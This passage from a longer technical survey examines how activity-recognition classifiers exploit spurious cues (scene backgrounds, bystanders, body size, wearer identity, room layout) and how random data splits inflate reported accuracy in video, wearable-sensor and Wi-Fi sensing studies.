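| GPT-4o Mini | 41.9% | 66.3% | 37.2% |
| Phi 3.5 | 29.1% | 73.3% | 31.4% |
| People | 99.6% | 98.5% | 99.2% |

Only the background changed, so it must account for the differences between the columns. Without a helpful background, Phi 3.5 was barely better than guessing (25%), so nearly all of its success came from the background. All the models did almost perfectly on real footage of the same actions, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. The models date from 2024, and current ones may do much better.

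### Swapped backgrounds and newer models

*Seeing Beyond the Scene* (Zhou, Chung and Russakovsky, 2025) tested classifiers on clips in which software had cut out a person and pasted them into the setting of a different action. A conventional video classifier named the person's action in 11.7% of the clips and the action matching the background in 26.2%. The figures for CLIP, which used a single frame, were 4.3% and 15.1%.

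Distinctive backgrounds caused the most errors by CLIP. It classified 89% of the clips with a weather-forecast background as "presenting weather forecast", but backgrounds never caused it to classify a clip as "playing clarinet", presumably because people play the clarinet in many different places.

Zhou and colleagues also gave some models five answers to choose from, always including the person's action and the background's. The conventional classifier chose the person's action 35.8% of the time and the background's 55.4%. InternVL3, a large video-language model, did better but still chose the background's action slightly more often than the person's, at 48.4% against 45.7%. Making a version of InternVL3 larger improved only its accuracy on the person. Giving it more frames improved both figures, which suggests that movement helps when a model can use it.

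Removing the background from training raised the conventional classifier's accuracy on swapped clips from 9.6% to 23.3%, but lowered its accuracy on ordinary clips from 49.9% to 23.5%. A person's surroundings are often fair evidence of what they are doing, as the sea is for identifying a ship.

A video-language model can also report an action that nobody performs. *MASH-VLM* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) showed models an empty snowy mountain, and they described someone skiing. *MoHallBench* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this more systematically by asking ten open models about actions typical of the scene but missing from the clip. One of them, Qwen3-VL, was right 66.2% of the time for actions rare in that scene and 48.6% for the most frequent ones. Always answering yes would score 50%.

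The scene explains only part of that drop. Among frequent actions, Qwen3-VL correctly identified 66.6% of those closely tied to the scene, but only 41.7% of those common everywhere, such as picking something up. The model seems biased toward common actions whatever the scene, so a test based only on frequency would overstate the scene's effect.

Some newer models do use the whole clip. In *VideoNet* (2026), a test of specialised actions, GPT-5.4 improved significantly when it received the full video instead of its middle frame, but most open models improved only slightly. *Disentangling Where and When* (2026) audited a conventional classifier on cooking videos. The classifier recognised washing with about 90% confidence even though an explanation method marked fewer than one of the eight frames as important for motion. The sink or running water may have been enough. This finding comes from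 only five clips, and the paper treats it as a hypothesis to test, for example by freezing the video on one frame.

### Other people in the frame

There is much less evidence about the number of people in view. Sigurdsson and colleagues compared home videos showing one person with those showing several, and found no significant difference in accuracy. They interpret this to mean that the networks were not properly picking out the person. But networks that could pick out the person despite bystanders would give the same result, and removing the person did lower accuracy. An average over 157 activities could also hide an effect on a few of them.

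A classifier is more likely to have trouble with a second person in a clip when its training clips rarely contain one. Li, Carreira and colleagues (2020), in *The AVA-Kinetics Localized Human Actions Video Dataset*, counted the people in one frame from each of about 240,000 Kinetics clips. Most frames showed one person, the average was about 1.2, and frames with more than five people were very rare. Kinetics may therefore have too few crowd scenes to prepare a classifier for them, but these overall counts don't show whether the number of people differs between actions, which could let a classifier use it as a shortcut.

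The clearest failures come from an earlier stage, as probably happened with the teenagers' fighting game. When Weinzaepfel and Rogez examined their pose classifier's errors on the mimes, they found clips in which the tracking program had mixed up several people. In others, a spectator scored higher than the mime, so the classifier gave its answer for the wrong person. They do not report how often either problem happened.

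None of these studies added a bystander to a clip while keeping everything else the same. *Identifying Ethical Biases in Action Recognition Models* (Băltărețu, Benschop and van Gemert, 2026) used computer-generated videos that would have made this possible, but every video showed one person, and the paper left varying the number of people to future work. The best example of a bystander acting as a spurious cue is still Alan's origami classifier, which reacted whenever someone stood in the background.

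### What keypoints remove and what they keep

A list of joint positions omits background, clothing and skin colour, so a classifier can't use any of them as a direct shortcut. Băltărețu and colleagues tested some of these properties in colour video, using animated people who made the same movements. The classifiers could recognise jogging and cartwheels against any of three backgrounds, but their accuracy for golf changed a lot, and an autumn park made them more likely to give answers such as "golf" whatever the movement. Changing only the skin colour also altered some predictions, but after correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found no significant bias between particular skin tones.

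Raw keypoints do show how large the person appears. The person's height in the image is approximately

h = f × H / Z,

where H is the person's real height, Z is the distance to the camera and f is a constant that depends on the camera. Someone 180 centimetres tall at a distance of 3 metres appears as tall as someone 150 centimetres tall at 2.5 metres. If the person stood closer for the kicks than for the punches, a classifier could tell the two apart by the size of the skeleton. Rescaling the keypoints removes this cue, but not body proportions such as the length of the legs compared with the trunk.

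A person's standing position or habitual way of moving can identify them too. *Probing Identity-Specific Motion Signatures* (2026) tested whether networks could recognise basketball players by how they performed the same action. A single still frame helped, but several frames in order were more reliable. If one friend performs all the recorded kicks and another performs all the punches, a pose classifier may learn to distinguish the friends rather than the actions.

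Pose data can also retain the number of people. Weinzaepfel and Rogez describe a widely used pose classifier that takes the two highest-scoring skeletons in each frame, with the position and confidence of every joint. A bystander can be the second skeleton, or even the first if the joint detector gives them a higher confidence score than the performer.

Finally, keypoints are estimates, and errors in them can reduce accuracy more than reliance on scenery does. Weinzaepfel and Rogez's pose estimator always outputs a complete body, even when the legs are outside the frame, so some joints are guesses. On Kinetics, classifiers that used its joint coordinates scored 11 to 12%, about a third of the score from the pose features. On the mimed actions, the classifier that used three-dimensional coordinates scored 5.8%, lower than the colour network.

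### Six people in a drone-rescue dataset

In 2021, Chang Liu and Tamás Szirányi published a gesture recogniser meant to let people in distress signal to a rescue drone. A pose estimator located 18 joints in each frame, and a small four-layer network assigned the skeleton to one of ten gestures. Liu and Szirányi reported more than 99% accuracy on both the training and test data. Varga (2026) argues in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"* that this score doesn't show whether the system would work for people it wasn't trained on.

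Only six people appear in the data, which Liu and Szirányi split at random into 90% for training and 10% for testing. If each person contributed equally, one person would make up about 17% of the data, so the test set would be too small to hold all of even one person's data. Varga infers that Liu and Szirányi pooled the frames from all six people and divided them at random, which would put frames of every person in both sets.

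Nearly every test frame would then have a close copy in training, as with randomly split webcam frames. For a frame from the middle of a recording, the chance that both neighbouring frames are also in the test set is about 1% (0.1 × 0.1).

Varga calls the overlap mathematically unavoidable in one place and highly likely in another. The second description is more accurate, because the six people may have contributed different amounts of data, but a random split by frame is still by far the best explanation of the 90:10 division.

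The rest of Varga's evidence is weaker. Varga considers it suspicious that the test accuracy was slightly higher than the training accuracy throughout, but this can happen even with a proper split. Keras, the software library Liu and Szirányi used, averages the training score over each pass through the data, while the network is still improving, and measures the test score at the end of the pass. Varga also showed the curves to three language models, which all flagged a possible problem, but Varga had asked them specifically whether there were signs of one.

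Varga did not retrain the network with different people in the training and test sets, so nobody knows how far the 99% would fall. Researchers have measured such drops for body-worn sensors, but we can't apply those figures to this system. HaGRID, a collection of more than a million photos of hand gestures, avoids the problem by splitting its data by person.

Varga suspects that the network learned cues specific to the performers. But if all six people performed all ten gestures equally often, knowing who is in the picture would not help predict the gesture, so a failure on strangers would result from too little variety in the training data rather than a shortcut. Testing on people left out of training would expose either fault, but with only six people, even a good result would be weak evidence that the network could handle the variety of strangers a rescue drone might meet.

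## Motion sensors worn on the body: the wearer's size and identity

Readings from a motion sensor worn on the wrist depend on the wearer, though not on background or lighting. Two people making the same movement produce different readings because they differ in arm length, in how they strap on the sensor, and in how they move. In activity recognition, these differences mostly make a classifier less accurate on people who weren't in its training data. In medical diagnosis, where all of a person's recordings usually have the same label, a classifier can use these differences as a shortcut, recognizing the person instead of signs of the condition.

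### How body size and sensor position change the readings

The formula that may explain the basketball glove's trouble with tall players, a = ω²r, shows how much arm length can matter. Suppose two people both swing a straight arm at 10 radians per second (ω), or about one and a half turns per second, and the distance from shoulder to sensor (r) is 0.55 metres for one and 0.70 metres for the other. The accelerations are

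10² × 0.55 = 55 m/s² and 10² × 0.70 = 70 m/s²,

or about 5.6 and 7.1 times the acceleration due to gravity. The angles and the timing are identical, yet the longer arm gives a reading 27% higher.

A longer arm does not always give a higher reading. If two hands travel at the same speed v, the acceleration is v²/r, so at 6 metres per second it is about 65 m/s² for a 0.55-metre arm and 51 m/s² for a 0.70-metre arm. In a relaxed swing, the arm behaves roughly like a pendulum, and its length mainly changes the timing. If both arms were simple pendulums starting from the same angle, the longer one would take 13% longer per swing, but both would have the same acceleration at the lowest point. Dividing every reading by the wearer's arm length would correct some movements and distort others.

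Weight does not appear in these formulas, but it could still matter indirectly by changing how a person moves or how firmly the sensor sits on soft tissue. *A "one-size-fits-most" walking recognition method for smartphones, smartwatches, and wearable accelerometers* (2022) lists height and weight among the things that affect walking signals, along with age, sex, posture, walking speed, and the sensor's location, orientation and attachment. The method is designed to handle this variety by using properties that all walking shares, such as its regular rhythm.

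Sensor position matters for the same reason as arm length. Sliding a wristband five centimetres up the longer arm in the example lowers the reading from 70 to 65 m/s². Turning the band changes how much gravity each axis measures. If a horizontal axis tilts by 20 degrees, it measures 9.8 × sin 20°, or about 3.4 m/s², even when the arm is still.

*Mapping E-textiles Design Pain Points and Generative AI Opportunities* (Liu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes workshops in which people who design clothing with built-in electronics said that a model trained with the sensor in one place does not generally work with it in another, and that differences between bodies make this worse. They were reporting professional experience rather than measurements. A survey, *Towards Generalizable Human Activity Recognition* (Cai, Guo and colleagues, 2025), repeats an earlier finding that accuracy can drop by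 42.4% when conditions change. That figure covers a mixture of changes, so it reveals little about the effect of body size.

### How far random splits inflate scores

Three papers compared a random split with a split by person on the same recordings. *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning* (Saeb, Lonini and colleagues, 2017) used phone recordings of everyday activities such as walking and sitting. *Subject Cross Validation in Human Activity Recognition* (Dehghani, Glatard and Shihab, 2019) used fitness exercises recorded with nine sensors on each person. *Too Good To Be True* (Tello, Degeler and Lazovik, 2024) used the public datasets PAMAP2 and MHEALTH.

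| Recordings | Random split | Split by person |
|---|---|---|
| Saeb and colleagues: 30 people, 6 activities | 98% correct | 91 to 93% correct |
| Dehghani and colleagues: 17 people, 33 exercises, best classifier | F-score 0.96 | F-score 0.89 |
| Tello and colleagues, PAMAP2: 9 people, 12 activities | F-score 0.90 | F-score 0.82 |
| Tello and colleagues, MHEALTH: 10 people, 12 activities | F-score 0.98 | F-score 0.82 |

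Dehghani and colleagues conclude that random splits inflate scores by about 10%, or 16% when the windows overlap. They do not say whether they mean percentage points or a share of the score, but the difference is small when scores are high. A 10% correction lowers a score of 0.90 to 0.80 if they mean points and to 0.81 if they mean a share, and a 16% correction lowers it to 0.74 or 0.76.

More importantly, these figures describe only two of the four classifiers tested, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The nearest-neighbour classifier labels a new window using the labels of the three most similar training windows, so near-copies in the training set can determine its label. The other two classifiers scored much lower, and their scores hardly changed between the two kinds of split. Both reduce each class to a summary, such as its average, so a near-copy of one window helps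 them little.

In the overlapping version, each five-second window started 0.2 seconds after the previous one, so the two shared 4.8 seconds. This produced almost nine times as much data. The overlap raised the scores of the same two classifiers with a random split, but not with a split by person. The additional windows contained hardly any new information about the exercises.

The windows in the study by Tello and colleagues also overlapped, by half in MHEALTH and by about 80% in PAMAP2. Their exact figures need some caution because each split by person tested the classifier on only two people, and the paper gives the same by-person scores for both collections, to two decimal places on two measures. One pair is probably a misprint, because other results differ between the collections. With a split by person, for example, the classifier recognised standing 68% of the time in PAMAP2 and 39%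 in MHEALTH, compared with 92% and 100% with a random split.

Splitting the data by person removes two things that help the classifier, near-copies of the test windows and other data from the test person. Tello and colleagues argue that researchers tend to blame the whole drop in performance on differences between people and overlook the near-copies. Their results for worn sensors cannot separate the two effects, but they also tested motion detectors in a single home. The F-score fell from 0.87 with a random split to 0.58 when they kept each day's data together. The training and test data came from the same home, so new people are unlikely to explain the drop, although the household's behaviour may have varied from day to day.

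### The cost of a new person in three datasets

Comparing two tests measures the effect of a new person more cleanly if neither contains near-copies of the training data. In *Bridging Generalization and Personalization in Human Activity Recognition via On-Device Few-Shot Learning*, Kang, Moosmann and colleagues (2025) compared leaving out one session with leaving out one person. In the session test, the classifier had already learned from the same person's other sessions.

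| Dataset | People | Movements | Sensors | Accuracy on a new person | Drop from a known person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RecGym | 10 | 12 gym exercises | Motion and the body's electrical capacitance | 90.4% | 0.74% |
| QVAR-Gesture | 20 | 10 hand gestures | Motion and changes in electric charge | 67.1% | 25.89% |
| Ultrasound-Gesture | 7 | 8 hand gestures | Ultrasound | 91.9% | 6.00% |

If the drops are percentage points, accuracy on known people was about 91%, 93% and 98%. The QVAR gestures were therefore not especially hard to recognise until the classifier was tested on people who weren't in its training data. QVAR had the most participants, so a shortage of people in training does not explain the drop.

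The movements may be part of the explanation, because a gym exercise has a prescribed form, while people can draw a gesture in the air in many ways. The charge sensor may also respond to something that varies between people, such as skin or clothing. Kang and colleagues point to strong differences between users in the QVAR signals, but this mostly restates the result. The three datasets differ in people, movements and sensors, and the study did not vary these separately.

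The drop can also be small because the classifier already does poorly on new sessions from people it was trained on. If the same person's sessions differ a lot, a new session is almost as difficult as a new person. This could be true of RecGym, where accuracy on known people was the lowest of the three.

### When recognising the person gives away the diagnosis

In diagnosis, each person either has the disease or does not, so knowing who is wearing the sensor usually reveals the label. This is not the case in a dataset where everyone performs every activity. A diagnostic classifier can learn to recognise a person from their recordings and assign the label that person had in training, which researchers call identity confounding. Identity is then a spurious cue, because it predicts the label perfectly when recordings are split randomly into training and test sets but is useless for a new patient.

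Saeb and colleagues illustrate the problem with four imaginary people and a classifier that receives only their walking speed. Two are healthy and walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and two have Parkinson's disease and walk at 0.6 and 0.2. Each person contributes ten recordings, all at that person's speed. With a random split, every speed in the test data also appears in the training data, and the classifier scores 100%. With a split by person, Saeb and colleagues expect roughly 50%, because the slow healthy person and the fast patient don't fit the general pattern that patients walk more slowly. A nearest-neighbour classifier would get all four people wrong, because the closest remaining speed always belongs to someone in the other group.

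They then simulated recordings by adding up four influences:

reading = a × disease + b × person + c × recording + d × noise.

Increasing b, which makes people differ more from one another, sharply raised the error in a split by person. With few people, the error in a random split stayed low. The split by person predicted the trained classifiers' error on ten simulated newcomers much better than the random split did.

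Saeb and colleagues found random splits in 28 of 62 studies that used phones or wearable sensors to predict clinical outcomes. Among the studies with usable figures, the median error was 5.6% with a random split and 13.0% with a split by person. These studies had different aims and patients, so the gap does not measure exactly how much random splits inflate accuracy, but it is in the expected direction. A later review, *Passive Sensing for Mental Health Monitoring Using Machine Learning*, found that only 1 of 42 studies had tested its model on data from outside the study.

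### The dispute over splitting by person

Two reviewers of the paper published their views alongside it in *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* (Little, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2017). Max Little agrees that classifiers can confuse identity with disease, but argues that splitting the data by person does not fix this and can mislead in a different way.

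Little imagines each person's recordings as a tight cluster. Leaving someone out of training removes their whole cluster, so the training and test data differ. The classifier may then fail because its training data lacked a necessary part of the pattern, which is a form of underfitting, rather than because it relied on identity. In that case, the score from a split by person would be too low, which could explain some of the gap that Saeb and colleagues attribute to identity. With few participants, this score also varies a lot depending on who is left out.

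Splitting the data by person does not remove other spurious cues either. If all the healthy participants are younger than the patients, a classifier can learn signs of age and still do well on people who were not in the training data. Little is concerned that researchers would trust such a result simply because they had followed the recommended procedure.

Gaël Varoquaux, the other reviewer, thinks the choice of test should depend on the method's intended use. A method for diagnosing new patients needs to be tested on new people, and one for following a known patient needs to be tested on that patient's later recordings. Varoquaux also advises against testing on one person at a time and recommends test sets of 10 to 20% of the data.

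In their reply, Saeb and colleagues argue that a random split makes no sense for diagnosing new patients. They write that in a small enough group, it would let one diagnose people with Parkinson's disease from the length of their noses. They concede that even a split by person can give inflated results if developers keep adjusting a classifier after seeing how it performs on the test people.

For diagnosis, this answers the main objection, because a new patient's recordings also form a cluster that was absent from training. The mismatch Little describes is therefore part of the task. But the points about age and small samples still apply. A split by person with 20 participants may well underestimate how accurate the same method would be after training on several hundred.

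### Shuffling the diagnoses

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Disease vs Participant Signatures*, found a way to measure identity confounding directly. Their procedure is a permutation test, which compares a real result with results from shuffled data:

1. Split the recordings at random, train a classifier with the true diagnoses and note its score.
2. Shuffle the diagnoses among the people, giving all of one person's recordings the same new label. A healthy person may now have the label "Parkinson's" on every recording.
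3. Train a new classifier on the shuffled labels, using the same split, and score it against those labels.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.

The shuffled labels contain no information about the disease, but each person still has the same label in the training and test sets. A classifier can therefore beat chance consistently only by recognising people. If the scores centre on an AUC of 0.5, it cannot recognise them, and if they are close to 1, it recognises them almost perfectly. To test whether the original classifier also learned about the disease, the researchers count how often a classifier trained on shuffled labels scores at least as well. If this is rare, the original classifier has probably learned more than identity.

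A further test checks that the recognition of people is not itself an accident. It takes the median score from the procedure above and compares it with medians from data in which the recordings no longer belong to particular people:

1. Shuffle the recordings across the whole dataset, which breaks their link with both the person and the disease.
2. Run the label shuffling on this scrambled data and note the median score.
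3. Repeat this many times, and count how often a scrambled median is at least as high as the real one.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues shuffled the recordings 1,000 times and the labels 300 times for each, so the test required 300,000 rounds of training.

They applied both tests to phone recordings from 11 men with Parkinson's disease and 11 age-matched men without it, each with at least 100 recordings. With a random split, a classifier trained on voice recordings reached an AUC of 0.952. The median AUC with shuffled diagnoses was 0.954, so there was no sign that the classifier had learned anything about the disease. Recordings of the men tapping on the screen also revealed identity, but a classifier trained on them did better with the true diagnoses than with nearly all the shuffled ones (p = 0.014). The same tests work on any recordings with one diagnosis per person, including those from body-worn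 motion sensors.

Chaibub Neto and colleagues also simulated the kind of data Little had described, with recordings clustered by person but otherwise independent, and included no disease effect. A random split still gave an AUC of 0.89, so random splitting misleads even under Little's assumptions. But the real data partly supported Little. With a split by person, the tapping results were erratic with 22 men but much clearer with 290 participants, as one would expect if the classifier had been underfitting.

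The test for identity can give a kind of false positive. In another simulation, the disease was the only difference between people, yet the median with shuffled labels rose to 0.55 and the test was positive for identity confounding. A median of 0.55 is much less worrying than one of 0.95, so the size of the median is more informative than whether the test is significant.

Chaibub Neto, Pratap and colleagues (2019) later found strong identity confounding in three collections of Parkinson's data and advised against random splits altogether (*Detecting the impact of subject characteristics on machine learning-based diagnostic applications*). They also noted that the method does not directly suit activity recognition, where each person has many labels. One possible extension is to shuffle labels only within groups that share a property. *Predictive modelling using neuroimaging data in the presence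 of confounds* does this with brain scans, shuffling only among people of the same gender or from the same site.

### Telling body size apart from identity

Height and arm length help make a person recognisable, but so do rhythm, posture and habit. *Identifying the signature of prospective motor control in children with autism* (Cavallo, Romeo and colleagues, 2021) took care that body size could not reveal the diagnosis. The study recorded 1,600 movements of 20 autistic and 20 typically developing children reaching for a bottle. The two groups were similar in age, gender and IQ, and their average heights were 137.7 and 140.4 centimetres.

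The classifier's accuracy in telling children with autism from those without was 100% with a random split and 75% with a split by person, which was still better than chance. When Cavallo and colleagues shuffled the diagnoses among the children, every run with a random split still scored above 50%, and the perfect score with the true diagnoses was not significantly better than these scores. A classifier could also identify each child without error. Training on 4 children was enough for a perfect diagnosis score with a random split, but with a split by person, accuracy was at chance with 4 or 10 children and rose to 61% with 20 and 75% with 39.

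Because the groups were matched, average height is unlikely to have been a cue to the diagnosis. But children within each group still differed in height, typically by 8 or 9 centimetres, and this may have helped the classifier recognise them. The study therefore cannot show how much of a child's "signature" came from body size and how much from style.

None of these studies measures how much accuracy a classifier loses because of the wearer's size alone. *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models* (Spisak, 2022) presents a test that could help with part of this. It checks whether a model's predictions depend on one named property, which could be height, but the paper demonstrates it on brain data. A simple physical experiment would be to move a sensor along one person's arm, which changes r without changing the wearer. This would imitate only one effect of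 being taller, because a tall person may also move differently.

### The same person on another day

Even one person's movements vary. *Challenges in building machine learning models for movement recognition in sports*, which Vec, Tomažič and colleagues presented at a conference in December 2025, analyzes 3,486 dart throws by 13 amateurs, each wearing a sensor on the back of the hand. Eleven of them came for two sessions, and the other two came for seven and eight sessions over two months.

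The researchers could not attach the sensor at exactly the same angle each time, so they converted its readings into two values that do not depend on the angle. If L is the acceleration with gravity already removed, and g is the direction and strength of gravity,

vertical part = (L · g) / |g|,

horizontal part = |L − (vertical part) × g / |g||.

They then trained a classifier for each participant to tell throws in the first session from throws in the second. If nothing had changed between sessions, each would have been right about half the time. The classifiers were right every time for nine of the 13 participants, and between 82% and 98% of the time for the other four.

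Vec and colleagues conclude that the amateurs' technique had changed. The way the sensor was attached could explain part of the result, because the conversion corrects for a turned sensor but not for one worn closer to the fingers or strapped on more loosely. The timing, however, favours a real change in technique. The four participants with imperfect scores had returned within three days, while the other nine had waited at least six. Everyone had to put the sensor on again, so differences in attachment do not readily explain why sessions were easier to tell apart after longer gaps. This evidence is limited, because only four people had imperfect scores and one of them still scored 98%.

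For one of the two participants with many sessions, the classifier confused neighbouring sessions more often than distant ones, as it would if the technique were changing gradually. This pattern was weaker in the other participant, and the supporting correlations were not significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

Changes between sessions also made people harder to recognise. A classifier trained on data from every session identified the thrower 98% of the time, but when it was trained on half of each person's sessions and tested on the rest, it failed for most participants. A high score on a random split may therefore come partly from recognising what a person's data looked like on a particular day. Even a device meant for a single user needs to be tested on a later session.

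In a small project with only one participant, a classifier can also learn to tell the recording days apart instead of the movements, if all the overarm throws come from Monday and all the underarm throws from Thursday. The bubbles in Dietterich's insect photos were a similar shortcut.

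## Wi-Fi sensing: recognising the person or the room instead of the action

A Wi-Fi router and a laptop can detect movement without a camera or wearable sensor, because a person moving between them changes the signal. Researchers have used this to recognise falls, gestures and everyday activities. But the signal also depends on the room and the person's body. Several published classifiers with reported accuracies above 95% scored about 20 to 66% in later tests on people not in their training data.

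### What the receiver measures

Wi-Fi waves reach the receiver along many paths at once. One path is direct, and others bounce off walls, furniture and people. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Versatile Human Sensing Through Wi-Fi Beamforming Feedback*, write the channel, meaning everything that happens to the signal on its way, as a sum over these paths. For one frequency f and one pair of antennas, it simplifies to

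h = Σ a × e^(−j2πfτ),

where a is the strength of a path and τ its travel time. The second factor gives the phase, the point in its cycle that the wave has reached when it arrives. Waves that arrive in step reinforce each other, and waves that arrive out of step partly cancel.

Now let s be the sum of all the paths that stay the same, such as reflections from walls, and let b be a single path that bounces off a moving arm. The strength of the combined signal is given by

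|h|² = |s|² + |b|² + 2|s||b| cos φ,

where φ is the difference in phase between s and b. At 5 GHz a wave is about 6 centimetres long, so lengthening the arm's path by 3 centimetres turns reinforcement into cancellation. If |s| is 1 and |b| is 0.2, the strength falls from 1.2 to 0.8.

In this formula, s depends on the room. Moving a cupboard changes the strength and phase of s, so the same arm movement may raise the signal where it used to lower it. The term b depends on the body. A larger person reflects more of the signal and blocks more of the other paths, and a person's way of walking affects how φ changes over time. A classifier receives only the combined result, so it can't directly separate the part that comes from the action.

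Wi-Fi devices make this measurement at many closely spaced frequencies, called subcarriers. The resulting table of strengths and phases is called channel state information, or CSI. In CSI-HAR, a public dataset of seven activities, each recording has 52 subcarriers and 600 to 1,100 time steps. Many researchers turn this table into a coloured picture and train an image classifier on it. Because the fixed paths make some subcarriers stronger than others throughout a recording, the room should appear in these pictures as a pattern of stripes.

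### Varga's re-analyses

Domonkos Varga of Nokia Bell Labs retrained a series of Wi-Fi classifiers, which he had not done with the drone-rescue gesture recogniser. He started with ImgFi, a small network for CSI pictures, in *Critical Analysis of Data Leakage in WiFi CSI-Based Human Action Recognition* (Varga, 2024). *Exposing Data Leakage in Wi-Fi CSI-Based Human Action Recognition* (Varga, 2024) covers three more methods: one by Jiao and Zhang, who also developed ImgFi, one by Jawad and Alaziz, and one by Shahverdi and colleagues, who sharpened the edges in the pictures before classifying them. *Mitigating Data Leakage in a WiFi CSI Benchmark for Human Action Recognition* (Varga, 2024) examines the networks that Moshiri and colleagues published with CSI-HAR. *Why Partitioning Matters* (Varga and Cao, 2025) retests a later version of the edge-sharpening method.

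Each method was run twice, once with a random split and once with a split by person. The other two datasets are WiAR, with 16 actions, and Widar3.0, from which the studies used six gestures.

| Method | Dataset | Published | Rerun, random split | Rerun, new people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImgFi | WiAR | 99.9% | 99.0% | 23.4% |
| ImgFi | Widar3.0 | 99.8% | 99.5% | 47.4% |
| Jiao and Zhang | WiAR | 99.4% | 95.5% | 23.1% |
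| Jiao and Zhang | Widar3.0 | 99.3% | 99.2% | 45.6% |
| Jawad and Alaziz, AlexNet | WiAR | 99.2% | 97% | 21.5% |
| Moshiri and colleagues, best network | CSI-HAR | 95.5% | 92.2% | 66.4% |
| Shahverdi and colleagues, 2023, one type of edge sharpening | CSI-HAR | 97.9% | 97.0% | 61.4% |
| Shahverdi and colleagues, 2024 | CSI-HAR | 92% | 92.9% | 60.7% |

The ImgFi figures are for precision, the share of a class's predictions that are correct, averaged over the classes. The others are for accuracy.

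According to Varga, the original researchers converted all the recordings into pictures or signals and then split these at random, so the same people appeared in both the training and test data. The ImgFi paper does not describe its split, and Varga inferred that it was random mainly because rerunning the method with a random split came close to the published score. Varga and Cao first became suspicious because the accuracy on noisy Wi-Fi pictures was as high as one would expect on clear photographs.

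The rerun accuracies do not always closely match the published ones. One of Jiao and Zhang's networks, a ResNet-50, reached only 80.1% on WiAR in the rerun, compared with a published 99.4%. Varga suspects that the original study used altered copies of the training images without reporting it, and found that longer training also improved the score. A random split is still by far the most likely explanation for the published figures, because no rerun with new people came close to them.

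Even the lowest scores are above chance, which is about 6% for WiAR, 17% for the Widar3.0 gestures and 14% for CSI-HAR. The classifiers had therefore learned something about the actions that carried over to people outside the training data, but their accuracy was far too low for a product.

### How much of the drop comes from the new person

Varga attributes the inflated scores to having the same people in the training and test data. Near-copies probably contributed too, at least in WiAR, which yielded 62,415 pictures from 10 volunteers and 16 actions, or about 390 for each volunteer and action. The volunteers are unlikely to have repeated each action 390 times, so many of these pictures must show the same performance, perhaps measured on different subcarriers or antennas. As with the body-worn sensors, the drop from 99.0% to 23.4% therefore probably reflects the loss of both near-copies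 and familiar people.

CSI-HAR gives cleaner evidence. Three volunteers performed each of the seven activities 20 times, which makes 420 recordings, so each is a separate performance. Accuracy still fell by 26 to 36 percentage points for the three methods in the table. The new person is the most obvious reason, though something else may have changed between volunteers, such as the position of a chair.

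These drops may also exaggerate the problem. The classifiers were trained on only two people, and more variety in training might have helped them considerably, as Little argued about medical recordings. They were tested on only one person, and at least two of the re-analyses used the same person, the third volunteer. If this volunteer moved unusually, accuracy would be lower in all of those re-analyses.

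The results for individual activities suggest that such a test can be unstable. In the re-analysis of Moshiri and colleagues' networks, falls remained easy to recognise with a new person. With the 2023 edge-sharpening method, the classifier mistook about half of the falls for running or standing up and labelled 95% of the running as walking. Both results come from the same dataset, but someone designing a fall alarm could draw opposite conclusions from them.

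A random split can also make an improvement to a method look larger than it is. Shahverdi and colleagues reported that edge sharpening raised accuracy from 91.2% to as much as 97.9%. In Varga's test with a new person, accuracy was 58.6% without it and 61.4% with it, a difference of four recordings (82 correct compared with 86) in a test set of 140.

Varga describes the classifiers as learning features of individuals instead of actions. But in CSI-HAR, unlike in the medical recordings, identity could not predict the label, because every volunteer performed every activity equally often. The classifiers more probably learned what walking looks like when these particular people do it, which would mean they failed on strangers because the training data covered too few people.

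### A new room, with the old one subtracted

Changing the room can lower accuracy as much as changing the person. In a small 2024 study, a classifier that distinguished sitting, standing and sleeping was right only about 30% of the time in a second environment, compared with 33% for random guessing. What it had learned did not carry over, but this result does not show whether it had associated features of the first room with particular postures.

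Zhang and colleagues' system, BeamLens, lost much less accuracy in new rooms. Modern Wi-Fi devices routinely send the router a compressed summary of the channel, which an ordinary laptop nearby can pick up. BeamLens uses this summary to compute a map of the reflections, with the direction in which each path leaves the router on one axis and its delay relative to the direct path on the other. Two routers, one with its antennas in a horizontal row and the other with them in a vertical row, provide two views of the body.

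Walls and furniture appear on these maps as well as people, so BeamLens removes what was already there:

1. Before each session, it records the empty room for several seconds and averages the maps into a background.
2. During the session, it rescales each new map, and the background, to values between 0 and 1.
3. It subtracts the background from the new map and replaces any negative result with 0.

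As a formula,

cleaned map = max(rescaled map − rescaled background, 0).

If a wall has the value 0.8 on both maps, the difference is 0 and the wall disappears. If the value where someone is standing rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the difference of 0.4 is kept. But the person may also block a reflection, lowering another value from 0.6 to 0.3. Negative differences are set to 0, so the person's shadow is lost. Zhang and colleagues therefore call the procedure background suppression, not an exact separation of the human reflections. A wave that bounces off the person and then off a wall did not exist in the empty room, so it should also remain after the subtraction and leave some of the room in the data.

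Zhang and colleagues tested BeamLens on eight people who performed 12 activities in two laboratories and a corridor. They compared a classifier trained on data from all three places with one trained on data from only two and tested in the third. For the first classifier, they kept each labelled recording entirely in the training, validation or test set, so near-copies from one recording could not inflate the score.

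| Test room | Trained in all three rooms | Trained in the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory 1 | 91.3% | 87.8% |
| Laboratory 2 | 89.5% | 87.3% |
| Corridor | 89.7% | 86.6% |

The loss was only 2.2 to 3.5 percentage points, and some of it may come from having less training data. In a separate test, leaving one person out of training lowered average accuracy from 90.2% to 87.2%.

These results are good, but the tests changed little besides the room. The same eight people appeared in every room, and the researchers placed the devices at the same distances and had participants stand in the same position between them. Each room also needed its own recording with nobody in it. This requires no labels, but someone has to empty the room, and moving a sofa afterwards would make that recording outdated. No test combined a new room with a new person, as a customer's home would.

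It is also unclear how much the subtraction contributed. Zhang and colleagues removed other parts of BeamLens one at a time, such as one of the two views, but never the subtraction alone. They did train a version on the raw feedback, without maps or subtraction, and it scored 87.1% when all the rooms were familiar, only three points below BeamLens. They do not report its score in an unfamiliar room, which would have been much more informative.

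### Counting what several people are doing

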